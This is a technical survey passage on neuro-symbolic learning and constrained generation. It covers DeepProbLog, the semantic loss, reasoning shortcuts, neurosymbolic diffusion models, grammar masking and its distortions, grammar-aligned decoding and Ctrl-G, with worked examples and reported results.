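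$$P(\text{sum}=3)=p_0q_3+p_1q_2+p_2q_1+p_3q_0 .$$

The program finds these four pairs from a one-line definition of addition. Training raises the logarithm of the probability of the correct sum, and the gradient flows back through the formula into the network. For example,

$$\frac{\partial \log P(\text{sum}=3)}{\partial p_1}=\frac{q_2}{P(\text{sum}=3)} .$$

Suppose the network gives every digit a probability of 0.1 for the first image. For the second, it gives 0.8 to a 2 and 0.05 each to 0, 1 and 3. A sum of 3 then has probability 0.095, and the pair (1, 2) accounts for 0.08 of that, or 84%. The training step mainly makes the network more likely to read the first image as a 1, almost as if someone had labelled it.

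The extreme sums help start this process, because only 0 + 0 makes 0 and only 9 + 9 makes 18. Once the network can recognize a 0, it can learn to recognize a 1 from pairs that sum to 1, and so on. If the training set includes pairs of equal digits, only the correct reading of the digits fits all the sums. If the network read the digit $a$ as $\alpha(a)$, two images of $a$ would add up to $2\alpha(a)$, which must equal $2a$, so $\alpha(a) = a$.

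DeepProbLog learned faster and was more accurate than a plain network that sorted pairs of images into the 19 possible sums. After training on single digits, it could also add three-digit numbers with a small change to the program, though somewhat less accurately because the network had more digits to misread. Later systems also lose accuracy on longer numbers. When van Krieken and colleagues compared several on sums of two 15-digit numbers, the best got 77% to 79% right, which corresponds to about 99% accuracy on each of the 30 digits.

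Much of this transfer comes from the program. In another test, Manhaeve and colleagues wrote a sorting program that was complete except for the decision whether to swap two numbers. After training on lists of two to six numbers, the system sorted lists of 64 perfectly. The network had learned only how to compare two numbers, since the program already contained the rest of the sorting procedure.

### The semantic loss

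DeepProbLog needs a label for each example. The semantic loss, $-\log p_\theta(V)$, needs only the rule, so a developer can also apply it to unlabelled data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, defined it for a network with $n$ yes-or-no outputs, where output $i$ is 1 with probability $p_i$, independently of the others. For a formula $\alpha$, the loss is, up to a constant factor,

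$$L(\alpha,p)=-\log\sum_{x\models\alpha}\ \prod_{i:\,x_i=1}p_i\prod_{i:\,x_i=0}(1-p_i),$$

where $x\models\alpha$ means that the outputs $x$ satisfy the formula.

Take the rule that exactly one of three outputs is 1, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The three valid results have probabilities

$$0.7\cdot0.8\cdot0.9+0.3\cdot0.2\cdot0.9+0.3\cdot0.8\cdot0.1=0.504+0.054+0.024=0.582,$$

so the loss is $-\ln 0.582\approx0.54$. Raising the first probability slightly makes a valid result more likely, at a rate of 0.46, while raising the second or third makes it less likely, at rates of 0.39 and 0.38. Training therefore favours the output that is already ahead, whether or not it is the correct one.

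Using logic as a training signal can help when most images have no label. Xu and colleagues trained a network to recognize digits from 100 labelled images and a large number of unlabelled ones. Adding the semantic loss for "exactly one digit" raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. But a standard penalty for uncertain predictions, which uses no logic, reached 96.3%, so most of the gain probably came from pushing the network toward confident predictions. When every image had a label, the semantic loss made no real difference.

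The rule matters more when the output has a complex structure. Xu and colleagues trained networks to find the shortest path through a 4×4 grid with missing connections, and to predict how people rank four kinds of sushi.

| Task | Loss | Single outputs correct | Valid answers | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | Standard | 85.9% | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Shortest path | With semantic loss | 83.1% | 69.9% | 28.5% |
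| Ranking | Standard | 75.8% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| Ranking | With semantic loss | 72.4% | 55.3% | 13.6% |

The semantic loss raised validity far more than correctness. About 41% of the valid paths were also correct with it, compared with about 80% without it. A loss that rewards every valid path equally would be expected to have this effect. With the semantic loss, 30% of the paths and 45% of the rankings were still invalid.

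### Why the sum is expensive

The formula for the semantic loss adds up one term for each valid output, and there are often too many to list. A ranking of four items uses 16 yes-or-no outputs, one for each item in each place, and only 24 of their 65,536 combinations are valid rankings. Twenty items have about $2.4\times10^{18}$ valid rankings.

A circuit avoids listing the outputs by reusing intermediate results. The rule "exactly one" requires only going through the outputs in order and keeping two running probabilities.

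| After output | No 1 so far | Exactly one 1 so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ($p=0.7$) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 2 ($p=0.2$) | 0.3 · 0.8 = 0.24 | 0.7 · 0.8 + 0.3 · 0.2 = 0.62 |
| 3 ($p=0.1$) | 0.24 · 0.9 = 0.216 | 0.62 · 0.9 + 0.24 · 0.1 = 0.582 |

The work now grows in proportion to the number of outputs, whereas the work of computing the sum directly grows with the square of that number. Xu and colleagues used a compiler that finds such savings automatically and produces a circuit of AND and OR gates. The inputs of each AND gate must depend on different outputs so that their probabilities can be multiplied, and the inputs of each OR gate must never be true together so that their probabilities can be added. A forward pass through the circuit computes the loss, and a backward pass computes the gradient for every output.

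Some rules have no small circuit. If $p_{ij}$ is the probability that item $i$ is in place $j$, the probability of a valid ranking is

$$\operatorname{perm}(O)\prod_{i,j}(1-p_{ij}),\qquad O_{ij}=\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}},$$

where perm is the permanent, the quantity at the centre of VP ≠ VNP. The 2026 proofs of that conjecture therefore imply that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute this loss exactly grows faster than any fixed power of the ranking's length. Developers have to approximate it for long rankings.

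### Drawing digits that satisfy a program

The systems described so far predict labels. *VAEL*, by Misino, Marra and Sansone, instead puts a ProbLog program inside an image generator. The generator is based on a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers and a decoder turns such a list back into an image. In VAEL, some of the numbers describe style, and the others determine the probabilities of the digits. ProbLog uses these probabilities to choose two digits, and the decoder draws them. As in DeepProbLog, each training image shows two digits and is labeled only with their sum.

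To generate an image of two digits that sum to 3, ProbLog chooses among (0, 3), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 0) in proportion to their probabilities. The chosen digits always satisfy the program, but the image may not show them clearly. In a test, VAEL generated images together with their sums, and a separate classifier read the digits. The digits it read matched the sum 79% of the time, compared with 51% for a similar autoencoder without the program. If errors on the two digits were independent, 79% would mean that the classifier read about 89% of the digits as intended.

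VAEL also needed less data. It scored 42% with 10 training images for each pair of digits, while the other autoencoder scored 28% with 100 per pair. VAEL had an advantage in this comparison because the program specifies that each picture contains two digits and that the label is their sum. In an easier version with only the digits 0, 1 and 2, the other autoencoder caught up with 24,000 training images.

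A user can replace the program after training. If the new program multiplies and the user asks for 12, ProbLog chooses among (2, 6), (3, 4), (4, 3) and (6, 2). The decoder needs no retraining because it receives only the digits and the style. Misino and colleagues show examples for multiplication, subtraction and powers, but give no accuracy figures for them. This works only if the network has attached the right meaning to each digit, which a high score on sums does not guarantee.

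### Logic penalties in other generators

A more common approach keeps the generator's design and adds a penalty to its training loss. Upreti and Belle (2026), in *Logic Tensor Network-Enhanced Generative Adversarial Network*, did this with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1. "A and B" gets the product of the two values, and "not A" gets one minus the value of A. Their generator draws digits or places points in a plane, and small networks score statements such as "this is a 3". For digits, the logic term had a weight of 0.1 and the term for realistic images a weight of 0.6, so breaking a rule could lower the total loss if it made the images more realistic.

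Fuzzy logic avoids the computationally intensive sum, but its values depend on how the developer writes the formula. When Xu and colleagues tried a fuzzy version of the rule "exactly one", one way of writing it always gave the value 1, so the network learned nothing from it. The semantic loss is the same for all equivalent formulas.

The semantic loss is harder to use with an autoregressive model, because the probability of each token depends on all the earlier ones. Suppose a sequence of 30 bits must contain an even number of 1s. If the bits are independent, the calculation only has to track the probability that the count so far is even and the probability that it is odd. In an autoregressive model, two partial sequences, both with an even number of 1s, can give different probabilities for the next bit, so the circuit can't merge them. An exact calculation may then have to go through all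 537 million valid sequences.

*A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* therefore uses an approximation. The method draws a sequence from the model and computes the probability of each token given all the others. It then treats these probabilities as independent so that a circuit can add them up. The result describes the model only near the sampled sequence, and van Krieken and colleagues classify the method as a heuristic.

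For continuous data, Baheri (2026), in *Logic-Guided Vector Fields for Constrained Generative Modeling*, added a rule to flow matching, a relative of diffusion. The network learns a velocity $v_\theta$ that carries random points to data points. In training, a random point $x_0$ and a data point $x_1$ define a straight path $x_t=(1-t)x_0+tx_1$, and the network learns to predict its direction, $x_1-x_0$. The rule enters through a function $\ell$ that is zero for valid points and grows with the size of the violation. Baheri used it as a penalty in training and again during sampling, where it corrects the velocity:

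$$\tilde v(x,t)=v_\theta(x,t)-\eta(t)\,\nabla\ell(x).$$

In the tests, points in a plane had to stay on one side of a line, inside a ring, or outside three circular obstacles. The full method reduced violations by 82%, 79% and 59%, respectively.

| Rule | No logic | Penalty in training | Penalty and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One side of a line | 2.2% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| Inside a ring | 5.65% | 3.45% | 1.20% |

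Most of the improvement came from the correction. The training penalty, as the paper defines it, should have no effect. It is the average of $\lambda(t)\,\ell(x_t)$, where $\lambda(t)$ is a weight that grows with time, and $x_t$ depends only on the random point and the data point. Changing the network's parameters doesn't change the penalty, so its gradient is zero. The differences between the first two columns may come from chance variation between training runs, or Baheri's code may differ from the formula.

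Some violations remain because the correction can move points only a limited distance. In the ring test, the correction alone can move a point at most about 0.35 units over the whole path, so it can't bring back a point that would end up further outside than that. The correction can also distort the distribution. With the three obstacles, the generated points matched the data less well than those from ordinary flow matching.

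### Why a penalty cannot give exact validity

Upreti and Belle (2026), in *Generate in the Chart, Not on the Boundary*, argue that some rules are out of reach for any penalty. Suppose a table of flights must satisfy the equation

$$\text{departure}=\text{scheduled time}+\text{delay}.$$

A generator that spreads its probability smoothly has no chance of satisfying this equation exactly, as with the exact linear equations that standard generators failed to learn. Upreti and Belle prove that no penalty can change this, however large its weight.

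The proof does not apply to inequalities such as "the drop-off is later than the pick-up". A penalty could reduce violations of an inequality to zero in practice, but it may get too little signal to do so. Upreti and Belle consider a penalty based on the score

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{b-a}{s}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and $s$ is the typical difference between $b$ and $a$ in real data. The curve is almost flat except where $b-a$ is no more than a few times $s$. Let $R$ be the spread of the values themselves divided by the spread of their difference. For a generator that gets each value's distribution right but not the relation between them, only about one sample in $R$ gives a useful gradient. In one chemical dataset, the difference between two energies is about 100,000 times smaller than the energies themselves.

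Their solution is to let the network choose the difference and compute $b$ from it:

$$b=a+\ln(1+e^{z}).$$

The logarithm is positive for every real $z$, so $b$ is always greater than $a$. In the flight table, a program can compute the departure from the other two columns. This builds the rule into the output format as a hard constraint. A layer that moves invalid values to the nearest valid ones also guarantees validity, but in the worst case its differences were about 25 times further from the real distribution.

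### Right answers with the wrong digits

A logic loss measures only whether the symbols satisfy the rule and the label, so a network can score perfectly while misreading every symbol. Take, for example, images of 0 and 1 combined by XOR, which gives 1 if the two digits differ and 0 if they are the same. A network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 still gets every XOR right, because swapping both digits doesn't change whether they differ.

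| True digits | Correct label | Digits the network reads | Label it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

This is a reasoning shortcut. It fits the labels perfectly, so more examples of the same kind can't correct it. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) reports that 20 networks trained on this task all learned to predict the labels, but 11 had swapped the digits.

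Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, showed how to count the possible shortcuts. Let $\beta$ be the program that computes the label from the symbols $c$, and let $\alpha$ be a way of misreading the symbols. A reading fits the training data if

$$\beta(\alpha(c))=\beta(c)$$

for every combination of symbols that occurs there. If one network reads each XOR image separately, only the correct reading and the swap pass this test. If a single network reads both images together, it can replace each of the four pairs with either of the two pairs that have the same label. That gives $2^4=16$ readings, 15 of them wrong.

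The number of possible readings depends on the data as well as the rule. Digit sums allow only one reading when every pair of digits occurs in training, but missing pairs can create shortcuts, where the network misreads digits and still gets the training sums right. Suppose the digits 2, 3 and 4 occur only in the sums 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. A network that reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2, and 4 as 3 gets both right, because 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6. But it would add 3 and 4 and get 5 instead of 7.

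On MNIST-Half, a digit-sum test that allows shortcuts, van Krieken and colleagues found that DeepProbLog got 98% of the sums right but only 43% of the digits. On test pairs from outside the training distribution, it got 6% of the sums right.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that reports a red light whenever it detects a pedestrian makes the right decision every time. If the developer reuses the network in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could drive into the pedestrian, even if the rule is correct in both vehicles. Formal verification would not reveal the problem, because a proof that the car stops for whatever the network labels a pedestrian would not show that it stops for real pedestrians.

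### Remedies and their costs

The most reliable remedy is to label some of the symbols. In the example with 2, 3 and 4, six readings fit the two sums, and labelling images of the digit 2 leaves only the correct one. But these methods are attractive mainly because nobody has to label the symbols, and a task like driving may involve a great many.

A second task can also help. If the network must predict the product of the two digits as well as their XOR, the swap no longer works, because it turns (1, 1) into (0, 0) and changes the product from 1 to 0. This requires another set of labels and a task that happens to give different answers when the digits are swapped. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) cites earlier research in which shortcuts persisted when a system learned tasks one after another, unless training kept returning to the earlier concepts.

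Another remedy is to train a decoder to redraw the image from the symbols. This rules out readings that give different digits the same symbol, because the symbol would not determine which digit to draw. The XOR swap is still possible, since a decoder can learn to draw a 0 whenever the symbol is 1.

The drop from 15 shortcuts to one shows that the network's design matters too. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) encoded the rules and constraints together in one matrix. They also found that how a system connects the logic to the network is critical. Marconato and colleagues conclude in their overview that preventing shortcuts without expensive labels is still an open problem.

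### Why independent outputs cannot express doubt

If the data can't settle which reading is right, a system should at least be uncertain. For two different XOR images, it should give (0, 1) and (1, 0) a probability of one half each. Most neuro-symbolic predictors can't do this because they treat the symbols as independent. If each digit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, all four pairs get a probability of 0.25, and the predicted label is right only half the time. Let $a$ and $b$ be the probabilities that the first and second digits are 1. The probability that they differ is

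$$a(1-b)+(1-a)b,$$

which equals 1 only if one digit is certainly 0 and the other certainly 1. Training therefore makes the network certain of one reading, and chance decides which. van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, proved more generally that such losses make independent networks overconfident, and that their best solutions usually lie in separate regions, which makes training harder.

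Faronius and Dos Martires objected in 2025 that these results did not reflect typical tasks. They used a task in which the label is 0 only if both digits are 1. A label of 0 therefore shows the network which digits are 1s, and it can then work out the 0s from the other pairs. In van Krieken and colleagues' version of this test, a network that predicted each digit independently read 99.9% of the digits correctly, while one that chose among the four possible pairs read only 69%. Van Krieken and colleagues reply that this task has no shortcuts, so there is no uncertainty to represent. They prove that independent outputs can represent the right uncertainty only in rare cases, such as when the label does not depend on one of the symbols at all.

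Removing the independence assumption is not enough by itself. On XOR, an autoregressive network was just as overconfident with the ordinary semantic loss. That loss is zero for any division of the probability between (0, 1) and (1, 0), including all or nothing. The researchers then used a loss that is lowest when the two pairs are equally likely:

$$-\tfrac12\log p(0,1)-\tfrac12\log p(1,0).$$

This reduced the average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy from 55 to 10 percentage points. But on the task without shortcuts, the same loss lowered the share of correct digits from 99.9% to 88.8%, because it trained the network to be uncertain even where the data could have settled the answer.

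### Neurosymbolic diffusion models

The neurosymbolic diffusion models of van Krieken and colleagues represent uncertainty by filling in the symbols over several steps. The symbols are independent within a step, but each step depends on the earlier ones. For two XOR images with different digits, the model can sample the first digit at random and then assign the opposite digit to the second. It then gives each of the two readings a probability of one half, and the predicted label is always right.

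Ordinary masked diffusion learns from complete examples, but here the training data includes labels only for the final answers, not for the symbols. During training, the model therefore makes several guesses at the symbols and keeps the one that agrees best with the known answer. It then learns to restore hidden parts of that guess and to predict the answer through the program. Another term in the loss rewards variety among the guesses, so that the model doesn't settle on one too early. To make a prediction, the model draws several sets of symbols, runs the program on each and takes the most common answer.

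On MNIST-Half, van Krieken and colleagues compared two forms of the variety term. The general form rewards variety among all digits, while the label-based form rewards it only among digits that fit the label. BEARS is an earlier method that combines several independent networks to represent uncertainty.

| Method | Sums correct | Digits correct | Sums correct outside the training distribution | Gap between confidence and digit accuracy |
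|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic loss | 99.6% | 42.9% | 0.5% | 70.6 points |
| BEARS with DeepProbLog | 99.2% | 43.3% | 6.3% | 36.8 points |
| Diffusion, general variety | 99.1% | 79.4% | 10.9% | 37.9 points |
| Diffusion, label-based variety | 99.1% | 71.2% | 28.3% | 4.6 points |

The label-based form was much better calibrated, but it needs a compact circuit for the rule. The choice of form mattered even more in another test, MNIST Even-Odd, where the general form got only 0.4% of the digits right and the label-based form got 20.3%. Both got at most a tiny fraction of the sums right outside the training distribution. Representing doubt can help a developer choose which symbols to label, but it does not reveal which reading is correct.

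The stepwise approach also works on large problems without a circuit if the label has many parts that can be checked separately during training. In one test, a model estimated the cost of crossing each cell on a 30×30 map, and a standard program then found the lowest-cost route. Each cell had one of five cost levels, so there were $5^{900}$ possible sets of costs. The diffusion model predicted 97.4% of the routes correctly, compared with 80.9% for the best earlier method that uses discrete costs.

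On dashcam images, where rules determine which actions a car may take, the model did no better than BEARS at recognizing the concepts behind the decision. It scored 18.5 out of 100 and BEARS scored 19.3 on a measure that averages accuracy over rare and common concepts. DeepProbLog scored 10.4, although it predicted the permitted actions slightly better than the other two.

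## Text held to a grammar or required words during generation

A logic penalty only discourages violations, but when a model generates text, a program can prevent them by checking each candidate token before the model adds it. Developers do this to get valid program code, database queries and JSON, a common text format for data. How much a model needs this check depends on how well it has learned the rule from text alone.

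### Learning a grammar level by level

Code and data formats largely follow context-free grammars, which are sets of rules that expand abstract symbols into sequences of symbols until only visible tokens are left. For example, a list may consist of an opening bracket, some items and a closing bracket, and each item may itself be a list. As *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) explains, this nesting can link tokens any distance apart. A probabilistic grammar also gives each rule a probability, so it defines a distribution over strings.

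*How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained* (Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues, 2025) studied how much data a diffusion model needs to learn an artificial grammar with $L$ levels. Each symbol expands into $s$ symbols on the level below, in one of $m$ equally likely ways, and no two symbols share an expansion. The researchers generated 1,024 strings from each trained model and checked them against the rules at every level. The models learned the rules for neighbouring tokens first and needed more data to learn the higher-level rules. Models trained on a moderate amount of data produced strings whose short stretches were valid but did not fit together.

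This order follows from the statistics of the strings. Two expansions of the same symbol occur in the same surroundings, so a model can discover that they are interchangeable. It can then treat them as one symbol and look for interchangeable groups on the next level. The correlations that reveal these groups become weaker higher up. With $v$ symbols per level, their size at level $\ell$ is about $1/\sqrt{v^3m^{\ell+2}}$, while chance correlations in a sample of $P$ strings are about $1/\sqrt{v^2mP}$. The two are equal when

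$$P\approx v\,m^{\ell+1}.$$

Each extra level therefore multiplies the data needed by $m$, while the number of valid strings grows far faster. If every symbol has four expansions into two symbols each, going from three levels to four raises the number of strings per starting symbol from 16,384 to more than a billion. The data needed only quadruples, because the grammar provides intermediate clues that parity lacks.

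Favero and colleagues found a similar order in English. They trained a masked diffusion model with about 165 million parameters on web text. After 100 million tokens, its output was mostly disconnected words. After a billion, it contained well-formed phrases but no coherent sentences, and after ten billion, the text stayed coherent for longer. English has no exact test of validity, so the researchers measured correlations between tokens at different distances. Their result therefore concerns coherence rather than obedience to a rule.

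Autoregressive models can learn harder grammars. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained GPT-style transformers on artificial grammars whose sentences run to hundreds of tokens and are locally ambiguous, so a parser has to compare many possible structures. The transformers learned to generate these sentences accurately, while models like BERT did worse on very deep nesting. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that models handled errors at the start of a sentence better if their training data had included errors.

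### Meeting a stated requirement without enforcement

A model that writes good English can still fail to meet a requirement in its prompt. Collura, Tit and colleagues (*TRIDENT*, 2025) asked OpenAI models to write a sentence containing several given words in a given order. GPT-3.5 did so 64.5% of the time, GPT-4o 73.9%, GPT-4 83.3% and the reasoning model o1 99.8%.

All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and o1's score suggests that newer reasoning models rarely fail on a task this simple. But even with a 99.8% success rate, a program making 10,000 such requests would get about 20 faulty sentences.

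### Grammar masking

Grammar masking gives a probability of zero to every token that cannot lead to a valid string and rescales the others so that they add up to one. An incremental parser supplies the list of allowed tokens, as *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes. This is a program that reads the text so far and works out what may follow. If $\alpha(h)$ is the total probability that the model gives to the allowed tokens after the text $h$, the new probability of an allowed token $x$ is

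$$q(x\mid h)=\frac{p(x\mid h)}{\alpha(h)}.$$

The parser's units often differ from the model's tokens. For example, a model may write the operator "bvand" as several tokens, so the tool must also recognize the beginnings of words. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes how to work out in advance which tokens can form which words, so the check is fast during generation.

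Masking keeps invalid tokens out but changes how often the model produces each valid string. Suppose a model writes two tokens, and only {} and [] are valid. It starts with { 60% of the time and with [ 40% of the time. It then writes the matching bracket 10% of the time after { and 90% of the time after [.

| Output | Model alone | Model's distribution among valid outputs | With masking |
|---|---|---|---|
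| {} | 0.6 · 0.1 = 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.42 = 14% | 0.6 · 1 = 60% |
| [] | 0.4 · 0.9 = 0.36 | 0.36 / 0.42 = 86% | 0.4 · 1 = 40% |
| Anything else | 0.58 | 0% | 0% |

Masking does not change the first step, because either opening bracket can still lead to a valid string. At the second step, masking leaves only the matching bracket. *AdapTrack* (2025) states that any two valid outputs should keep the ratio of probabilities that the model gave them. Masking does not meet this goal here, since the model gives [] six times the probability of {}, but masking produces {} more often than [].

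Over a whole string $y$, masking gives

$$q(y)=\frac{p(y)}{\prod_t \alpha(h_t)},$$

so it favours the strings for which it had to overrule the model most. A model that has learned the grammar well gives almost all its probability to allowed tokens. Every $\alpha(h_t)$ is then close to 1, and masking changes little. The models that need enforcement most are therefore also the ones whose output it can distort most.

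Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, demonstrated the distortion with the open model Mixtral. When they asked it for a binary string ending in 1, it produced one about 90% of the time. They then used masking to impose a grammar that allows 00000 and every five-digit string starting with 1. Only 30% of the resulting strings ended in 1, because whenever the model began with 0, the mask allowed only 00000.

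Masking also doesn't fully guarantee valid output, because it checks whether a valid ending exists but not whether it fits within the maximum length. A model can keep opening brackets until it runs out of tokens. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, tested masking on requests that a model had to write as function calls of up to 128 tokens. About 95% of the outputs in JSON format met the constraint, as did 98% to 99% of those in a Python-like format. A stricter mask that also counted the remaining tokens raised both figures to 100%. It made generation 10% slower than with no constraint, compared with 8% slower for ordinary masking.

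### Grammar-aligned decoding

Park and colleagues use the name grammar-aligned decoding for sampling from the model's own distribution among valid outputs. To do this exactly, a sampler must multiply the probability of each token by $c$, the chance that the model would go on to finish a valid string without help:

$$Q(x\mid h)\propto p(x\mid h)\,c(h,x).$$

In the bracket example, $c$ is 0.1 after { and 0.9 after [, which gives the correct ratio of 0.06 to 0.36. Masking in effect replaces every $c$ above zero with 1. Like other sums over all valid outputs, $c$ is usually infeasible to compute exactly.

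Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, estimates these values from its own samples. It starts with $c=1$ for every permitted beginning, so it draws the first sample just as masking would. It then works backward through the sample, subtracting the probability of the tokens that the grammar ruled out from its estimates. If the first sample is {}, the estimate for { falls from 1 to 0.1, and the next sample starts with { 13% of the time. Once [] has also been sampled, the estimate for [ falls to 0.9 and the distribution is exactly right. The estimates never fall below the true values and converge to them as the number of samples grows.

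Longer strings have far more possible beginnings, so convergence can be slow. In Park and colleagues' tests, the distribution for some programming problems had barely improved after 2,000 samples. Getting closer to the model's distribution also did not always produce more correct programs. ASAp produced 1,588 correct programs out of 2,000 on one problem, compared with 12 for masking, but on another it produced 69, compared with 363 for masking.

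Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024), in *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, accept some distortion in return for less computation. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, instead estimate $c$ with a small, simple statistical model that they train once per grammar. They generate 1,000 texts from the language model without constraints, label each one as valid or invalid, and train the small model to predict validity from the parser's current state and the next token. During generation, they multiply the probability of each allowed token by the small model's prediction.

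| Method | Average KL divergence from the target | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.16 | 2.97 |
| ASAp | 0.35 | 16.62 |
| Learned correction | 0.04 | 2.52 |

The averages cover 14 small grammars for formulas about bits. The learned correction was probably faster than masking because it steered the model away from beginnings that force a long ending. ASAp did worse than masking here, but Özgü and colleagues stopped it after 100 samples per grammar because of the computation required. On a full grammar for database queries, a single ASAp sample took about 84 minutes. The learned correction took a few seconds, but it came closer to the target than masking on only three of four such queries.

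### Ctrl-G

A grammar rules out invalid tokens, but some requirements specify words that must appear. Masking disallowed tokens handles these requirements poorly because almost any next word is allowed until the text is nearly over. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a sentence had to end with "in the park", and a tool that only masked tokens attached the phrase to unrelated text. The paper's method, Ctrl-G, estimates throughout the sentence how likely the model is to meet the requirement.

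The requirement is written as a finite automaton, the kind of state machine also used to test what the taxi and Othello networks had learned. Three states are enough for the phrase "gets cold".

| State | Next state after "gets" | After "cold" | After any other word | Chance of success with one word left | With two words left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: phrase not started | B | A | A | 0 | 0.01 |
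| B: last word was "gets" | B | C | A | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| C: phrase complete | C | C | C | 1 | 1 |

The language model's own chance of success is again out of reach, so Zhang and colleagues train a hidden Markov model (HMM) on text that the language model has written. An HMM moves between hidden states at random and produces each word according to the current state alone. If $z$ is the hidden state, $a$ the state of the automaton and $\delta(a,w)$ its next state after the word $w$, the chance of success follows from the chances one word later:

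$$b_t(z,a)=\sum_{z'}p(z'\mid z)\sum_{w}p(w\mid z')\,b_{t+1}\big(z',\delta(a,w)\big).$$

The calculation starts at the maximum length, where the chance is 1 in state C and 0 elsewhere, and works backward. The table uses the simplest HMM, which has one hidden state and gives "gets" and "cold" a probability of 0.1 each at every position. In state B with two words left, the chance is 0.11, which is the probability of "cold" immediately (0.1) plus that of "gets" and then "cold" (0.1 · 0.1).

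For each possible next word, Ctrl-G multiplies the word's probability under the language model by the estimated chance that the finished text will satisfy the constraint if that word is chosen.

| Next word | Language model | Chance of success | Product | Ctrl-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gets | 5% | 0.11 | 0.0055 | 37% |
| is | 60% | 0.01 | 0.0060 | 40% |
| all others | 35% | 0.01 | 0.0035 | 23% |

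Masking would leave "gets" at 5%. If the next word is "is", the phrase "gets cold" has to fill the last two places, giving "The soup is gets cold". Ctrl-G still makes this mistake often in the example because an HMM with one hidden state doesn't capture which words go together. With more hidden states, the estimate for "gets" after "is" can be lower. A poor HMM affects the quality of the text, but the phrase is still guaranteed to appear as long as the HMM gives every word some probability, because the estimate is then zero only when the phrase no longer fits.

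The HMM needs training only once for each language model, and users can then change the automaton without retraining it. For TULU2, an open model with seven billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues trained an HMM with 32,768 hidden states and about two billion parameters on five million samples.

They tested this system on 800 story passages. The models had to continue a story or fill a gap in it, usually while including given phrases, keeping to a given length, or both. Human raters who did not know these requirements scored the text's quality from 1 to 5.

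| Task and system | Requirements met | Average quality | Requirements met and quality above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation, TULU2 alone | 23% | 3.83 | 21% |
| Continuation, GPT-4 | 57% | 4.40 | 56% |
| Continuation, Ctrl-G | 100% | 4.08 | 92% |
| Filling a gap, TULU2 alone | 12% | 2.71 | 6% |
| Filling a gap, GPT-4 | 36% | 3.44 | 24% |
| Filling a gap, Ctrl-G | 100% | 3.67 | 79% |

Enforcing the requirements did not lower quality compared with TULU2 alone. Ctrl-G's large gain in filling gaps probably comes from treating the text after the gap as part of the requirement, so that the HMM steers the new passage toward it. The comparison with GPT-4 is dated, and Collura and colleagues' results for o1 suggest that a reasoning model would now miss far fewer requirements.

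The computation Ctrl-G needs grows with the size of the automaton and with the square of the number of hidden states. An automaton has a fixed number of states, so it cannot track unlimited nesting. Limiting the text's length removes this obstacle in principle, but the automaton can become enormous. Dang and colleagues therefore extended the method to nondeterministic automata, which may have several possible next states and can be much smaller. For their database grammar, the nondeterministic automaton had 7,999 character-level states, compared with 57,263 for an ordinary one.

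They also corrected the remaining distortion with sequential Monte Carlo, which generates several texts in parallel and repeatedly copies the more promising ones and drops others. Generation with the HMM took 3 to 10 times as long as generation without constraints.

### Automata-guided beam search

Collura and colleagues' method uses an automaton without an HMM. A user writes the requirement as a formula in a temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "this word must come before that one", and a program turns the formula into an automaton. For each state, the program computes the distance $d$ to success, roughly the smallest number of tokens still needed. For "gets cold", $d$ is 2 in state A and 1 in state B if each word is one token.

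A beam search then discards any partial text whose distance exceeds the number of tokens left, $r$, so a text that reaches the end always satisfies the requirement. It also raises the score of tokens that reduce the distance. If $Z$ is a token's log-probability and $Z_{\max}$ is the highest at that step, the new score is approximately

$$\kappa Z_{\max}+(1-\kappa)Z,\qquad \kappa=\kappa_0+(1-\kappa_0)\min\!\left(1,\Big(\frac{d}{r}\Big)^{\gamma}\right).$$

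With the settings $\kappa_0=0.5$ and $\gamma=1$, the push $\kappa$ toward "gets" in state A is 0.625 when eight tokens are left and 1 when two are left. The method then ranks the finished texts by the language model's own probabilities and returns the highest-ranked one.

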